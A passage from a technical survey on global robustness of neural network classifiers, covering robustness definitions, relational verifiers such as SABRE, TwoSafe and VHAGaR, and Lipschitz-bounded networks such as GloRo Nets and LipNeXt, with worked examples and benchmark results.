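where $x'$ is drawn at random from the ball around $x$. The tolerance $t$ allows a few failures around each input, and $\rho$ allows a few inputs with too many failures. $R^*$ is the lowest value that Li and colleagues consider achievable. It is zero for the third criterion, but for the first two it equals the network's own error rate. A network with 10% errors may therefore fail on 10% of inputs before any of the tolerance $\rho$ is used up. Although the first two criteria refer to the correct class, the requirement as a whole does not penalise ordinary mistakes.

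### What the example passes and fails

To apply the last repair to the example, suppose realistic inputs of class A lie between 6 and 10. 98% of the realistic inputs of class B lie between 0 and 2.5, and the other 2% lie between 4 and 4.5. The network misclassifies this small group with 98.2% confidence.

| Definition, with $\varepsilon=0.3$ | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same class for all neighbours | Fails | 2.9 and 3.1 differ |
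| Score changes by less than 1 | Fails | The score can change by 3 |
| Abstention from 2.85 to 3.15 | Passes | The strip separates the classes |
| Asymmetric, above 90% confidence | Fails | 3.25 has 92.4% confidence and can cross the boundary |
| Symmetric, above 90% confidence | Passes | Confident inputs of different classes are at least 0.43 apart |
| Realistic inputs keep their class | Passes | None is within 0.3 of the boundary |
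| Realistic inputs get the generator's class, with at most 1% failures | Fails | At least 2% of class B is wrong |

Only the last result depends on the network's errors. Swapping the scores of the two classes makes the network wrong on 99% of realistic inputs (assuming that the classes are equally common) but changes none of the first six results. The definitions behind those six compare the network's outputs with each other, not with a correct answer. Most points in a large domain are unlabelled, so no correct answer is available for them. Fijalkow and Gupta get labels by building a separate generator for each class.

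### A grammar for the variants

Afzal and colleagues' grammar expresses many robustness conditions in a common form. A condition can use linear inequalities between scores and comparisons of a softmax probability with a fixed number, joined by "and" and "or". It applies to every $x$ in a ball around a given image $x_0$, so all the variants are local. They include:

- **Standard robustness:** $x$ has the same class as $x_0$.
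- **Relaxed robustness:** $x$ has the same class, or the network's confidence at $x$ is below $\tau$.
- **Strong robustness:** if the confidence at $x_0$ is high, $x$ has the same class and its confidence stays above a second, lower threshold.
- **Smoothness:** the probability of the original class changes by less than a set amount.
- **Top-$k$ robustness:** the $k$ highest-scoring classes stay the same, in any order.

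Strong robustness adapts a condition from *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021). The original condition sets a minimum for the raw score instead of the probability.

Requiring one of these conditions at many images $x_0$, instead of just one, gives a global definition. Apart from inputs exactly at a threshold, the correspondence is as follows:

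| Local condition | Required at | Global definition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every input | The impossible one |
| Standard | Every confident input | Asymmetric |
| Relaxed | Every input | Asymmetric, with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged |
| Relaxed | Every confident input | Symmetric |
| Smoothness | Every input | Limited score changes, measured in probability |

Smoothness at every input implies the asymmetric form at a suitable threshold. If the probability of a class can only change by less than 20 percentage points, a prediction with at least 70% confidence stays above 50%, so no other class can overtake it. Strong robustness at every input implies the asymmetric form directly. Top-$k$ robustness, like standard robustness, cannot hold at every input unless the same $k$ classes always come first. Otherwise, the set of leading classes has to change somewhere along the line between two images.

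The grammar does not cover the definitions based on realistic inputs, which allow a share of failures.

### Are guarantees on meaningless inputs worth their cost?

Most points in the space of possible images look like random noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include them because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones. If a threshold works for all inputs, it also works for every meaningful input, however "meaningful" is defined. A proof restricted to a generator's output may miss inputs that the generator cannot produce. Attackers and faulty sensors can also produce inputs that don't look like natural images.

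The drawback is that the threshold may be much too high for real images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found vulnerable inputs with margins that were, on average, 9.2 times higher than those found by searching dataset images. This could mean that the datasets miss real weaknesses, or that the worst inputs are noise that the network will never receive in practice. If the second explanation is right, the threshold needlessly excludes many real images from the guarantee.

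Li and colleagues also object that a ball can cross the true boundary between two classes, so a reported failure may not be a mistake. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens in local verification. They inspected the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for one classifier of handwritten digits and judged the network's answer reasonable in 79 of 695 cases, or 11%, although the paper gives the rate as 12.86%. For a CIFAR-10 network, they judged the answer reasonable in 35 of 615 cases, or 6%.

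Making the verifier ignore answers that several other classifiers rated as plausible rarely changed the overall verdict, because the verifier usually found a different counterexample for the same digit. The number of digits certified as robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. But these counterexamples were all close to real images, so the results don't show how many global counterexamples would be meaningless.

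Verifying a property over the whole input space makes the most sense when a network has a few physical inputs and nearly every combination can occur, as in aircraft collision avoidance. For photographs, a restricted domain is easier to justify, provided the people who deploy the network can defend their description of that domain.

### Can a threshold depend on the network's own confidence?

Networks are sometimes confident and wrong, which seems to undermine any definition based on confidence. In 2024, for example, Athavale and colleagues checked the fairness version of the asymmetric definition on a network trained on COMPAS data to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They found two nearly identical people of different ethnicity who received different predictions, one made with over 99% confidence. They could prove the property only for predictions with confidence above 99.9%.

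But the definition is meant to catch this failure. A proof that a network satisfies it establishes that confidence is low near a boundary, so this doesn't have to be assumed. Some networks do behave this way. Afzal and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that recognised a horse with 86% confidence. Small perturbations could change the answer, but never to another class with 80% confidence or more.

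A proof cannot reveal an error that is both confident and stable, such as the small group between 4 and 4.5 in the example. Comparing average confidence with accuracy would not reveal it either. If the two classes are equally common, the network is right on 99% of realistic inputs and reports 98.2% confidence on all of them, so it appears slightly underconfident.

The effect of the threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. If we divide both scores in the example by ten, every prediction stays the same, but confidence never exceeds 60%. The network then passes both forms at a 90% threshold because neither applies to any input. Multiplying the scores by ten instead raises confidence, and even the symmetric form fails at 90%. A proof at a given threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of realistic inputs exceeds it and how accurate the network is on them.

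Another weakness of the symmetric form is that it lets an attacker turn a confident, correct answer into an uncertain one. This may be acceptable if a person has time to review uncertain cases. But a car approaching a stop sign has to act even when its classifier is unsure, so the asymmetric form is the safer requirement there.

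## Verifying global robustness by comparing two runs

A violation of global robustness is a pair of inputs, neither of which is fixed in advance. Two runs are therefore always enough to expose a violation, which makes global robustness, like monotonicity, a 2-safety hyperproperty. Computer security has many such properties. For example, one can show that a program does not leak a password by proving that any two runs with different passwords and otherwise identical inputs produce the same visible output.

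### Two copies verified as one network

Self-composition places two copies of a network side by side and treats them as one larger network. A property of two runs then becomes a property of a single run, which existing verifiers can check. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, turn this idea into a general recipe. For the version of global robustness that limits the change in every score to $\beta$, it works as follows:

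1. Build a small network that generates the pairs. It takes any input $x$ in the domain and a change $\tau$ of at most $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, and outputs $x$ and $x+\tau$, clipped so that both stay in the domain.
2. Feed the two inputs into two copies of the network under test.
3. Build another small network that turns each pair of outputs into one number, which is zero or more exactly when the pair satisfies the property. Here the number is $\beta$ minus the largest change in any score.
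4. Ask an ordinary verifier to prove that this number is never negative for any $x$ and $\tau$.

The two auxiliary networks are exact and need no training, because a few ReLUs can compute maxima, minima and absolute values. For instance, $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Maxima and minima can in turn express "or" and "and", so the method also covers the definition that lets a network abstain.

Checking monotonicity requires changing only the auxiliary networks. To check that an output never falls when $x_1$ rises, the first auxiliary network takes two values for $x_1$ and one value for every other coordinate. It passes the smaller $x_1$ to the first copy and the larger to the second, and the final network subtracts the first copy's output from the second's. Boetius and Leue's published formula also lets the other coordinates differ between the copies. This is too strict, because a network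 could then pass only if its output did not depend on those coordinates.

The recipe needs a verifier that accepts networks with branching connections, such as α,β-CROWN. Boetius and Leue recommend the recipe for properties that have no specialised verifier, and as a baseline for those that do. They do not expect it to replace specialised methods.

### Why two copies are not enough

On the unit square, the earlier network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ outputs the larger of $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$. If two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, their outputs therefore differ by at most 0.2.

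Interval arithmetic puts the output of each copy in [0, 3], so it only shows that the difference between the outputs lies in [−3, 3]. These bounds don't depend on how close the inputs are, so they would be the same if the inputs could differ by 1.

Linear expressions give tighter bounds because parts of them cancel. The first ReLU is active in both copies, so its output changes by exactly as much as $x_1+x_2$. The second is undecided in both, so the verifier can only bound its output between the lines $z/2$ and $(z+1)/2$, where $z$ is the ReLU's input. One copy could be on the upper line and the other on the lower one, which adds as much as 0.5 to the difference. The total range is [−0.7, 0.7]. Even for identical inputs, the verifier would report a possible difference of 0.5.

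A complete verifier can remove this error by splitting on the state of the ReLU in each copy. But in a larger network, where each copy has dozens of undecided ReLUs, there are far too many combinations to check.

### Tracking the difference

A better approach is to bound the difference between the two runs directly, layer by layer. At an affine layer the biases cancel, so the output difference is the weight matrix times the input difference. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so if its input is larger by $\Delta$ in the first run, its output is larger by between 0 and $\Delta$.

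In the small network, each ReLU's input can differ by at most 0.2 between the two runs, so its output can too. The sum of the two outputs can then differ by at most 0.4, so tracking the difference with plain intervals gives [−0.4, 0.4]. This range is much smaller than the one from analysing two separate copies, even with linear expressions.

Linear bounds on the difference tighten this further. If $\Delta$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

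$$\frac{l\,(u-\Delta)}{u-l}\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z')\;\le\;\frac{u\,(\Delta-l)}{u-l},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the inputs of the ReLU in the two runs. For the second ReLU in the example, this puts the difference between $\Delta/2-0.1$ and $\Delta/2+0.1$, and the output difference shrinks to [−0.3, 0.3].

According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Wang, Huang and Zhu used these bounds in 2022 in a method called interleaving twin-network encoding. The method encodes two copies of the network together with the differences between corresponding neurons. RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, uses the same bounds along with information about each run. For instance, if a ReLU is inactive in both runs, the difference in its output is zero, and if it is active in both, the output difference equals the input difference.

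Both methods can fail to prove a true property because the linear bounds are loose. RABBit, also from 2024, tightens them with branch and bound, splitting on the state of a ReLU in a single run. It was built to answer a different question, whether one fixed perturbation can fool a network on several given images at once.

### SABRE: splitting on the sign of a difference

In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues released SABRE, which instead splits on whether a ReLU's input is larger in the first run or in the second. In the small network, one such split gives the exact range of the output difference. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences in $x_1$ and $x_2$, the input of the second ReLU differs by $d_1-d_2$. When this is positive or zero, the output of that ReLU rises by between 0 and $d_1-d_2$. The total difference then lies between $d_1+d_2$ and $2d_1$, so it is within [−0.2, 0.2]. The other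 case gives the same range. Splitting on the state of the ReLU in each run would also give this range, but can take four cases instead of two.

SABRE starts with RaVeN's bounds and splits only if they fail to verify the property. To choose the next difference to split, it uses the dual of the linear program to estimate how much each split would tighten the final bound. Unlike splitting on ReLU states, this procedure is incomplete. Even when the sign of every difference is known, each ReLU output can still change by anything between 0 and $\Delta$, so a gap can remain after all possible splits have been made.

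Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, where the task was to determine whether one output score can change by more than a set amount. The time limit was 7 minutes for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, 10 minutes for digits, and 30 minutes to 2 hours for the colour images. The table compares SABRE with splitting on single runs, using the better of two rules for choosing which ReLU to split.

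| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN alone | Added by splitting single runs | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE added about twice as many solved problems as single-run splitting did, but even counting those RaVeN solved, the total was only 319 of 817, or 39%. The gain depends heavily on how SABRE chooses the split, since choosing differences at random added 116 solved problems instead of 204.

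On CIFAR-10, the older kind of splitting did better only when the two images had to be very close. At a distance of 1/256 per colour value, it solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5, while at 3/256 it solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on a difference gains little when the difference is already small, and that this network has unusually many undecided ReLUs.

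The image problems are global only in a limited sense, because both images must lie within a small ball, of radius at most 12/256, around one given image. A proof therefore covers every pair of images in that ball but doesn't cover any other images.

### Adding confidence to the comparison

Definitions based on confidence pose a further difficulty because softmax contains exponentials, which most verifiers for ReLU networks cannot handle. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues solved this by approximating softmax. They built the two-copy network in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, bounded the softmax probability of the winning class using only its margin, and replaced the resulting S-shaped curve with 35 straight segments.

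With more than two classes, the margin does not fix the probability, so the bound is inexact. Apart from a small error due to the segments, the error can reach

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}$$

for $n$ classes. This is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a three-class network at 90% confidence, the verifier must therefore prove the property for every prediction whose approximate confidence exceeds about 73%. With ten classes the error reaches 0.5, and no useful threshold is left. Athavale and colleagues restrict the method to networks with two to five outputs.

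They tested networks of up to 50 neurons trained on tables of personal data. One predicts whether a bank customer is a good credit risk. This network had counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70%, but the verifier proved it robust above 75% for every tested $\varepsilon$ up to 1.0. A binary search found the 75% threshold in 45 seconds.

However, that proof may be vacuous. If 1.0 spans the full range of every feature, any two customers count as neighbours. The counterexamples show that the network predicts both classes, so any prediction above 75% confidence would have a neighbour that the network assigns to the other class, which would violate the property. The property could then hold only if no prediction exceeds 75% confidence.

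### TwoSafe: three zonotopes at once

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in June 2026, combines confidence thresholds with difference tracking. It propagates one zonotope for each run and a third for the difference between the runs. Each point in a zonotope is reached from the centre by moving along a set of fixed directions, each scaled by a multiplier between −1 and 1.

The first problem is to describe all the close pairs of inputs. Suppose one coordinate ranges from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If both runs use the same multiplier, their inputs are always identical, and the verifier misses pairs such as 0 and 0.1. With fully independent multipliers, the inputs can be a whole unit apart. Adding 0.1 of freedom to the second run alone lets its input range from −0.1 to 1.1, outside the domain. TwoSafe instead gives the runs one multiplier in common and a short private one each:

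$$x=0.5+0.45\,p+0.05\,s,\qquad x'=0.5+0.45\,p+0.05\,t,$$

with $p$, $s$ and $t$ between −1 and 1. The common part cancels in the difference, which is $0.05(s-t)$ and so lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Athavale and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that this encoding describes exactly the pairs that are in the domain and at most $\varepsilon$ apart.

The verifier then works through the network:

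1. At an affine layer, apply the weights to all three zonotopes. The constants affect the two runs but cancel in the difference.
2. At an undecided ReLU, replace the bent graph with a line and add a new direction for the error. The difference zonotope gets its own approximation, based on the difference accumulated so far.
3. At the output, take each pair of different classes $j$ and $k$. Use a linear program to check whether the first run can predict $j$ and the second $k$, both with enough margin, while their difference stays inside the third zonotope.
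4. If this is impossible for every pair of classes, the property holds. Otherwise run the network on the inputs that the linear program suggests, to see whether they are a real counterexample.
5. If they are not, split the problem and repeat.

A prediction with confidence above $\tau$ has a margin of at least $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$, so step 3 uses this margin in place of the softmax. The asymmetric definition requires only the first prediction to be confident, so the second run needs no minimum margin.

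A global robustness verifier cannot soundly cut the domain in half and check each half separately, as local verifiers do, because it would miss adversarial pairs that straddle the cut. If the cut is at 0.5, for example, the pair 0.46 and 0.54 has one member in each half, so neither check covers it.

TwoSafe splits the range of a multiplier instead. With $p$ between −1 and 0, both inputs range from 0 to 0.55, and with $p$ between 0 and 1, they range from 0.45 to 1. The two parts overlap, and every permitted pair lies within at least one of them. The overlap causes some repeated work, but it shrinks if further splits also shorten the private directions.

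### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues report that the largest network tested with their 2024 method had 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled four networks, the largest of which had 500 ReLUs. On the smallest, which has seven ReLUs and predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, both tools finished within about two seconds.

The ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ on inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a limit of two hours, TwoSafe took the following times:

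| Confidence threshold | Asymmetric definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No answer | 6,914 s |
| 70% | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| 99% | 182 s | 146 s |

A higher threshold leaves fewer pairs to rule out. For the symmetric definition, the number of splits fell from 168,798 at 60% to 2,838 at 99%. The 2024 method ran out of time on four of these six cases and reported false counterexamples on the other two.

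The ACAS Xu result covers only a narrow box in which three of the five inputs vary by 0.05 to 0.08. TwoSafe also checks that a proof is not empty by looking for at least one input whose confidence exceeds the threshold. ACAS Xu was the only benchmark on which it found none, so the certificates may concern predictions that never occur in this box.

The result for the 500-ReLU network is more convincing. That network classifies activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings, and the domain covers each sensor's full range, from −1 to 1. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, TwoSafe proved the network robust under both definitions at every threshold from 60% upwards, in at most 12.4 seconds. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it proved robustness under the asymmetric definition only at 99%, but under the symmetric one at both 90% and 99%. At 60%, it found a real counterexample to robustness under the symmetric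 definition. The older method ran out of memory every time.

For a particle classifier with 80 ReLUs from the physics laboratory CERN, the symmetric definition again held at a lower threshold, 80%, than the 90% at which TwoSafe could prove the asymmetric one. TwoSafe has no dedicated search for counterexamples, so where it ran out of time on the asymmetric definition, nobody knows whether the network violates that definition or the verifier was too weak.

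### VHAGaR: finding the threshold

The verifiers above check a threshold that the user chooses. VHAGaR, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen introduced in 2024, looks for the smallest margin that makes every prediction of a class $c$ safe. A direct formulation would require a statement about all inputs, which solvers for mixed-integer programs cannot accept. VHAGaR therefore searches for the most confident prediction that is still vulnerable:

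$$\max\;\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_c(x)\ge\delta\quad\text{and}\quad m_c(x')\le 0,$$

where $x$ is any possible image and $x'$ any permitted perturbation of it. The smallest safe threshold is just above this maximum.

The program contains two copies of the network, encoded as in the local verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a binary variable for every undecided ReLU. The solver maintains a lower bound on the threshold, which rises with every vulnerable input it finds, and an upper bound, which can fall when it rules out a set of cases. The user can stop the solver at any time and still have valid bounds.

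The second copy doubles the number of these 0–1 variables. VHAGaR reduces the work by finding dependencies between the copies. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. All the other pixels are the same in both copies, so any first-layer neuron that does not receive the blackened pixel has the same value in both, and the copies can share one 0–1 variable for it. If a first-layer neuron receives the pixel with a positive weight, its value cannot increase, so a neuron of this kind that is inactive for the original image is also inactive for the perturbed one.

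VHAGaR passes such relations on to later layers where the signs of the weights allow it. For other neurons, it solves small optimisation problems to check whether the value in one copy can exceed the value in the other. A pixel ball allows fewer shortcuts than a single black pixel because every pixel may change.

The solver also needs a good lower bound early, so that it can discard every case that cannot beat it. There is no given image to start from, as there is in an ordinary adversarial attack, so VHAGaR starts from up to 10,000 images with widely varying margins, some from a dataset and some random. It changes each image and its perturbation together by gradient steps, trying to raise the image's margin while keeping the perturbed version misclassified. VHAGaR uses the best result as the lower bound.

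The attack also supplies hints. If a ReLU is in the same state for more than 95% of the successful images, the solver tries that state first. A poor hint can slow the solver down but cannot make the result wrong.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a three-hour limit. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, to which they added a binary search over the threshold. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. Much of the speedup comes from the dependencies and attacks, since the full system was 78.6 times faster than the plain mixed-integer encoding.

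These gaps are differences in raw scores, so whether 1.9 is small depends on the scale of a network's scores. In some cases there was no gap. For one digit classifier, for example, VHAGaR found the exact margin above which blacking out a three-by-three-pixel square in the centre of an image cannot change its classification from 2 to 3. Marabou left a gap of 86.6 on the same problem.

### Sampling and what it gives up

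A simpler approach is to pick many inputs, at random or from a dataset, and test local robustness at each one. A test needs only one copy of the network and can use any local verifier or attack, so this approach works for much larger networks. But sampling can only give a lower bound on the safe threshold. If a vulnerable input has a margin of 5, the threshold must be above 5. Even if a million sampled inputs are all robust, a larger threshold may still be needed, because an untested input could be vulnerable.

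In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tests, VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 25.6 times higher than those from sampling random images. Sampling missed the most confident vulnerable inputs, which determine the threshold.

For example, at 90% confidence and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the one-input classifier from the previous section violates the asymmetric definition only for inputs between 0.22 and 0.3 from the boundary, or 1.6% of its domain. If we test a hundred random inputs, there is a 20% chance that none of them violates the definition. In an image space with thousands of dimensions, the share of inputs that violate it can be far smaller.

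If every sampled input passes an exact local check, the zero-failure bound gives a statistical guarantee. But this guarantee is weaker than global robustness because it tolerates rare failures, and it holds only for the distribution the inputs came from. Testing images of uniformly random pixels, for example, would reveal little about photographs.

### How this compares with local verification

| Verifier | Inputs it covers | Size of change | Largest network |
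|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with softmax bounds | All inputs | Up to 1.0 per feature | 50 neurons |
| TwoSafe, activity recognition | All inputs, each from −1 to 1 | Up to 0.01 | 500 ReLUs |
| TwoSafe, ACAS Xu | A narrow box | 0.001 | 300 ReLUs |
| SABRE, digits | Images within 12/256 of a given one | Up to 3/256 | 9,518 neurons |
| VHAGaR | All possible images | A blackened square, a brightness change and others | 2,077 neurons |
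| Tjeng and colleagues (local) | One digit at a time | 0.1 | 48,064 ReLUs |
| α,β-CROWN in 2026 (local) | One photograph at a time | Sometimes a single pixel | 138 million parameters |

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues already verified networks with about a hundred times as many ReLUs as TwoSafe's largest. Their perturbations were also larger, at 10% of each pixel's range, while TwoSafe's were at most 0.5% of each sensor's range. SABRE comes closest to local verifiers in network size, but its image domains are nearly local.

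TwoSafe needed no splits for any property it proved about the activity network, which has 561 inputs, but thousands for ACAS Xu, which has five, so a large number of inputs is not necessarily the main obstacle. The ACAS Xu network is deeper, so the difference between two runs has more layers in which to grow. The activity network was also trained with a penalty on large weights, and smaller weights amplify differences less. Athavale and colleagues did not test how much each factor contributed.

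## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The verifiers described so far start from a finished network and slow down as the number of undecided ReLUs grows. One can instead build a network with a known upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Certifying a new input then takes one run of the network and one comparison.

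### The margin certificate

The method works best with Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Let $f(x)$ be the list of all class scores, and suppose that for every pair of inputs

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

If the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the scores move by at most $L\varepsilon$ in total. The worst case for the predicted class is that its own score falls and a rival's rises by the same amount, $L\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ each. The gap between them then shrinks by $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, so the class cannot change if

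$$m(x)>\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=36/255$, a common test radius for colour images, the margin must exceed about 0.20. Multiplying all scores by 100 makes both the margin and $L$ 100 times larger, so the certified radius $m(x)/(\sqrt2L)$ stays the same.

A Lipschitz bound on the margin itself can be tighter. In the two-input network from the first section, class B always scores 2.25, and class A's score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The margin at the centre is 1.25, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of 0.625. This radius is exact, because the two scores are equal at (1.125, 0.5). The general formula gives 0.44, because it also allows for changes in B's score.

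### A global bound and local certificates

The bound $L$ is global because it holds for every pair of inputs. Every prediction with a margin above $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ is therefore stable, whatever the class. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define this property with a margin threshold, although $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ may be far above the smallest safe threshold, which VHAGaR searches for. A network that abstains whenever the margin is too small also satisfies the abstention definition.

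Each certificate is still local because it covers only the ball around one input. An input whose margin is too small gets no certificate, and $L$ alone does not determine how common such inputs are. Developers estimate their frequency from test images, usually using certified accuracy, the share of images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies.

### Why ordinary networks gain nothing

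Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so the usual method is to bound it by multiplying the constants of the layers. The constant of an affine layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The constant of ReLU is 1. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of $3^{10}=59{,}049$, and certifying a radius of 36/255 would then require a margin of about 11,800.

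The product is often far too high, because it is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers have already stretched. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Leino and colleagues obtained a bound of 12 million, although the steepest changes they found near the test images had factors of only 96 on average. They could not certify any test image with this bound.

### Training against the bound

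Leino and colleagues' solution, GloRo Nets, makes the bound part of training. The network gets one extra output for abstaining, whose score is

$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{j\ne c}f_j(x)+\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is the predicted class. This is the highest score whenever the margin is too small for a certificate. No training image has "abstain" as its correct label, so the ordinary training loss penalises uncertified answers as well as wrong ones. Training can reduce the loss by widening margins or by shrinking $L$, which the program updates as the weights change.

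On CIFAR-10, this reduced the bound from 12 million to 15.8. The true constant is at least 11.0, so the bound is fairly tight. The table gives percentages of test images, with both attacks and certificates at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

| Training | Correct | Correct under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |

The true robust accuracy of the GloRo network lies between 58.4% and 69.2%, because attacks can miss failures and a loose bound can fail to certify robust images. Certifying the entire test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomised smoothing certified more images (64.2%) but took over ten hours and gave only a statistical guarantee.

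With a global bound, the steepest place anywhere in the input space determines the certificates everywhere. Leino and colleagues prove that a global bound can still certify any finite set of inputs that local Lipschitz constants certify, though with a different classifier. That classifier's score is based on the distance to the nearest boundary between classes, so it changes at the same rate everywhere. The proof does not show that training will find such a classifier.

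### When the computed bound is too low

If the computed $L$ is too low, the certificates can be false. GloRo's code estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

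Tobler and colleagues also found a programming error in the GloRo code that an attacker could exploit. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which barely affects the network's true Lipschitz constant. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Their own certifier computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

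That proof still treats the network as a function on exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that rounding when the network runs can produce counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified certifier. He developed a method that accounts for the rounding and takes only milliseconds per input. He tested it only on networks of fully connected layers.

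### Layers that preserve length

Another way to control the product is to make every layer's constant exactly 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof that orthogonal matrices, those with $W^\top W=I$, do this:

$$\|W(x-x')\|_2^2=(x-x')^\top W^\top W(x-x')=\|x-x'\|_2^2.$$

Dividing an ordinary matrix by its spectral norm also gives a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the resulting layer shrinks every direction except the one the matrix stretched most. If a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and leaves another unchanged, dividing by 3 shrinks vectors in the second direction to a third of their length. After ten such layers, differences in that direction could be 59,049 times smaller, and any margin that depended on them would nearly vanish. ReLU also shortens vectors, because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Designers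 therefore prefer activations that sort pairs of values or take absolute values.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work and distinguishes three ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which pulls the matrices towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second uses a formula, such as the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$, to turn any matrix $\theta$ into an orthogonal one, but this requires extra computation. The third changes the training step so that an orthogonal matrix stays orthogonal.

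### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by a small rotation, approximated with a few terms of a series. The method corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

Hu and colleagues prove that a convolutional filter acting on one channel (one of the parallel grids of values inside the network) preserves length only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The proof assumes that content leaving one side of the image re-enters on the other. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. It moves a quarter of the channels by one position, in four different directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at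 radius 36/255 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6%.

The next table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on ImageNet. The values are percentages of test images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Correct / certified, radius 36/255 | Correct / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
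| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher than LiResNet's, with about 40 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, it was 3.6 points higher than BRONet's without extra data, but only 0.5 points higher than BRONet's when BRONet was trained with generated images. LipNeXt's gain in ordinary accuracy was larger.

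Progress on CIFAR-10 has also been greatest at small radii. At 36/255, certified accuracy rose from GloRo's 58.4% in 2021 to 81.7% for a LipNeXt network trained with generated images. At 108/255, AOL, a 2022 network, still has the highest certified accuracy without extra data, at 49.0%, compared with 45.9% for the better of two LipNeXt networks. However, AOL is much less accurate on unaltered images. Brau and colleagues report that each doubling of the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

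### The cost in accuracy

LipNeXt's 57% accuracy on ImageNet is far below the 82% of the ordinary classifier that Michaeli and Soudry tested. Part of the gap depends on the chosen limit on $L$, because a looser limit during training gives higher accuracy but smaller certified radii. Rescaling a finished network changes neither its accuracy nor its certified radii, but the limit matters during training because the loss depends on the absolute size of the scores. Under a tight limit, a network can make confident predictions only at inputs far from a class boundary, so it cannot fit sharp changes between classes.

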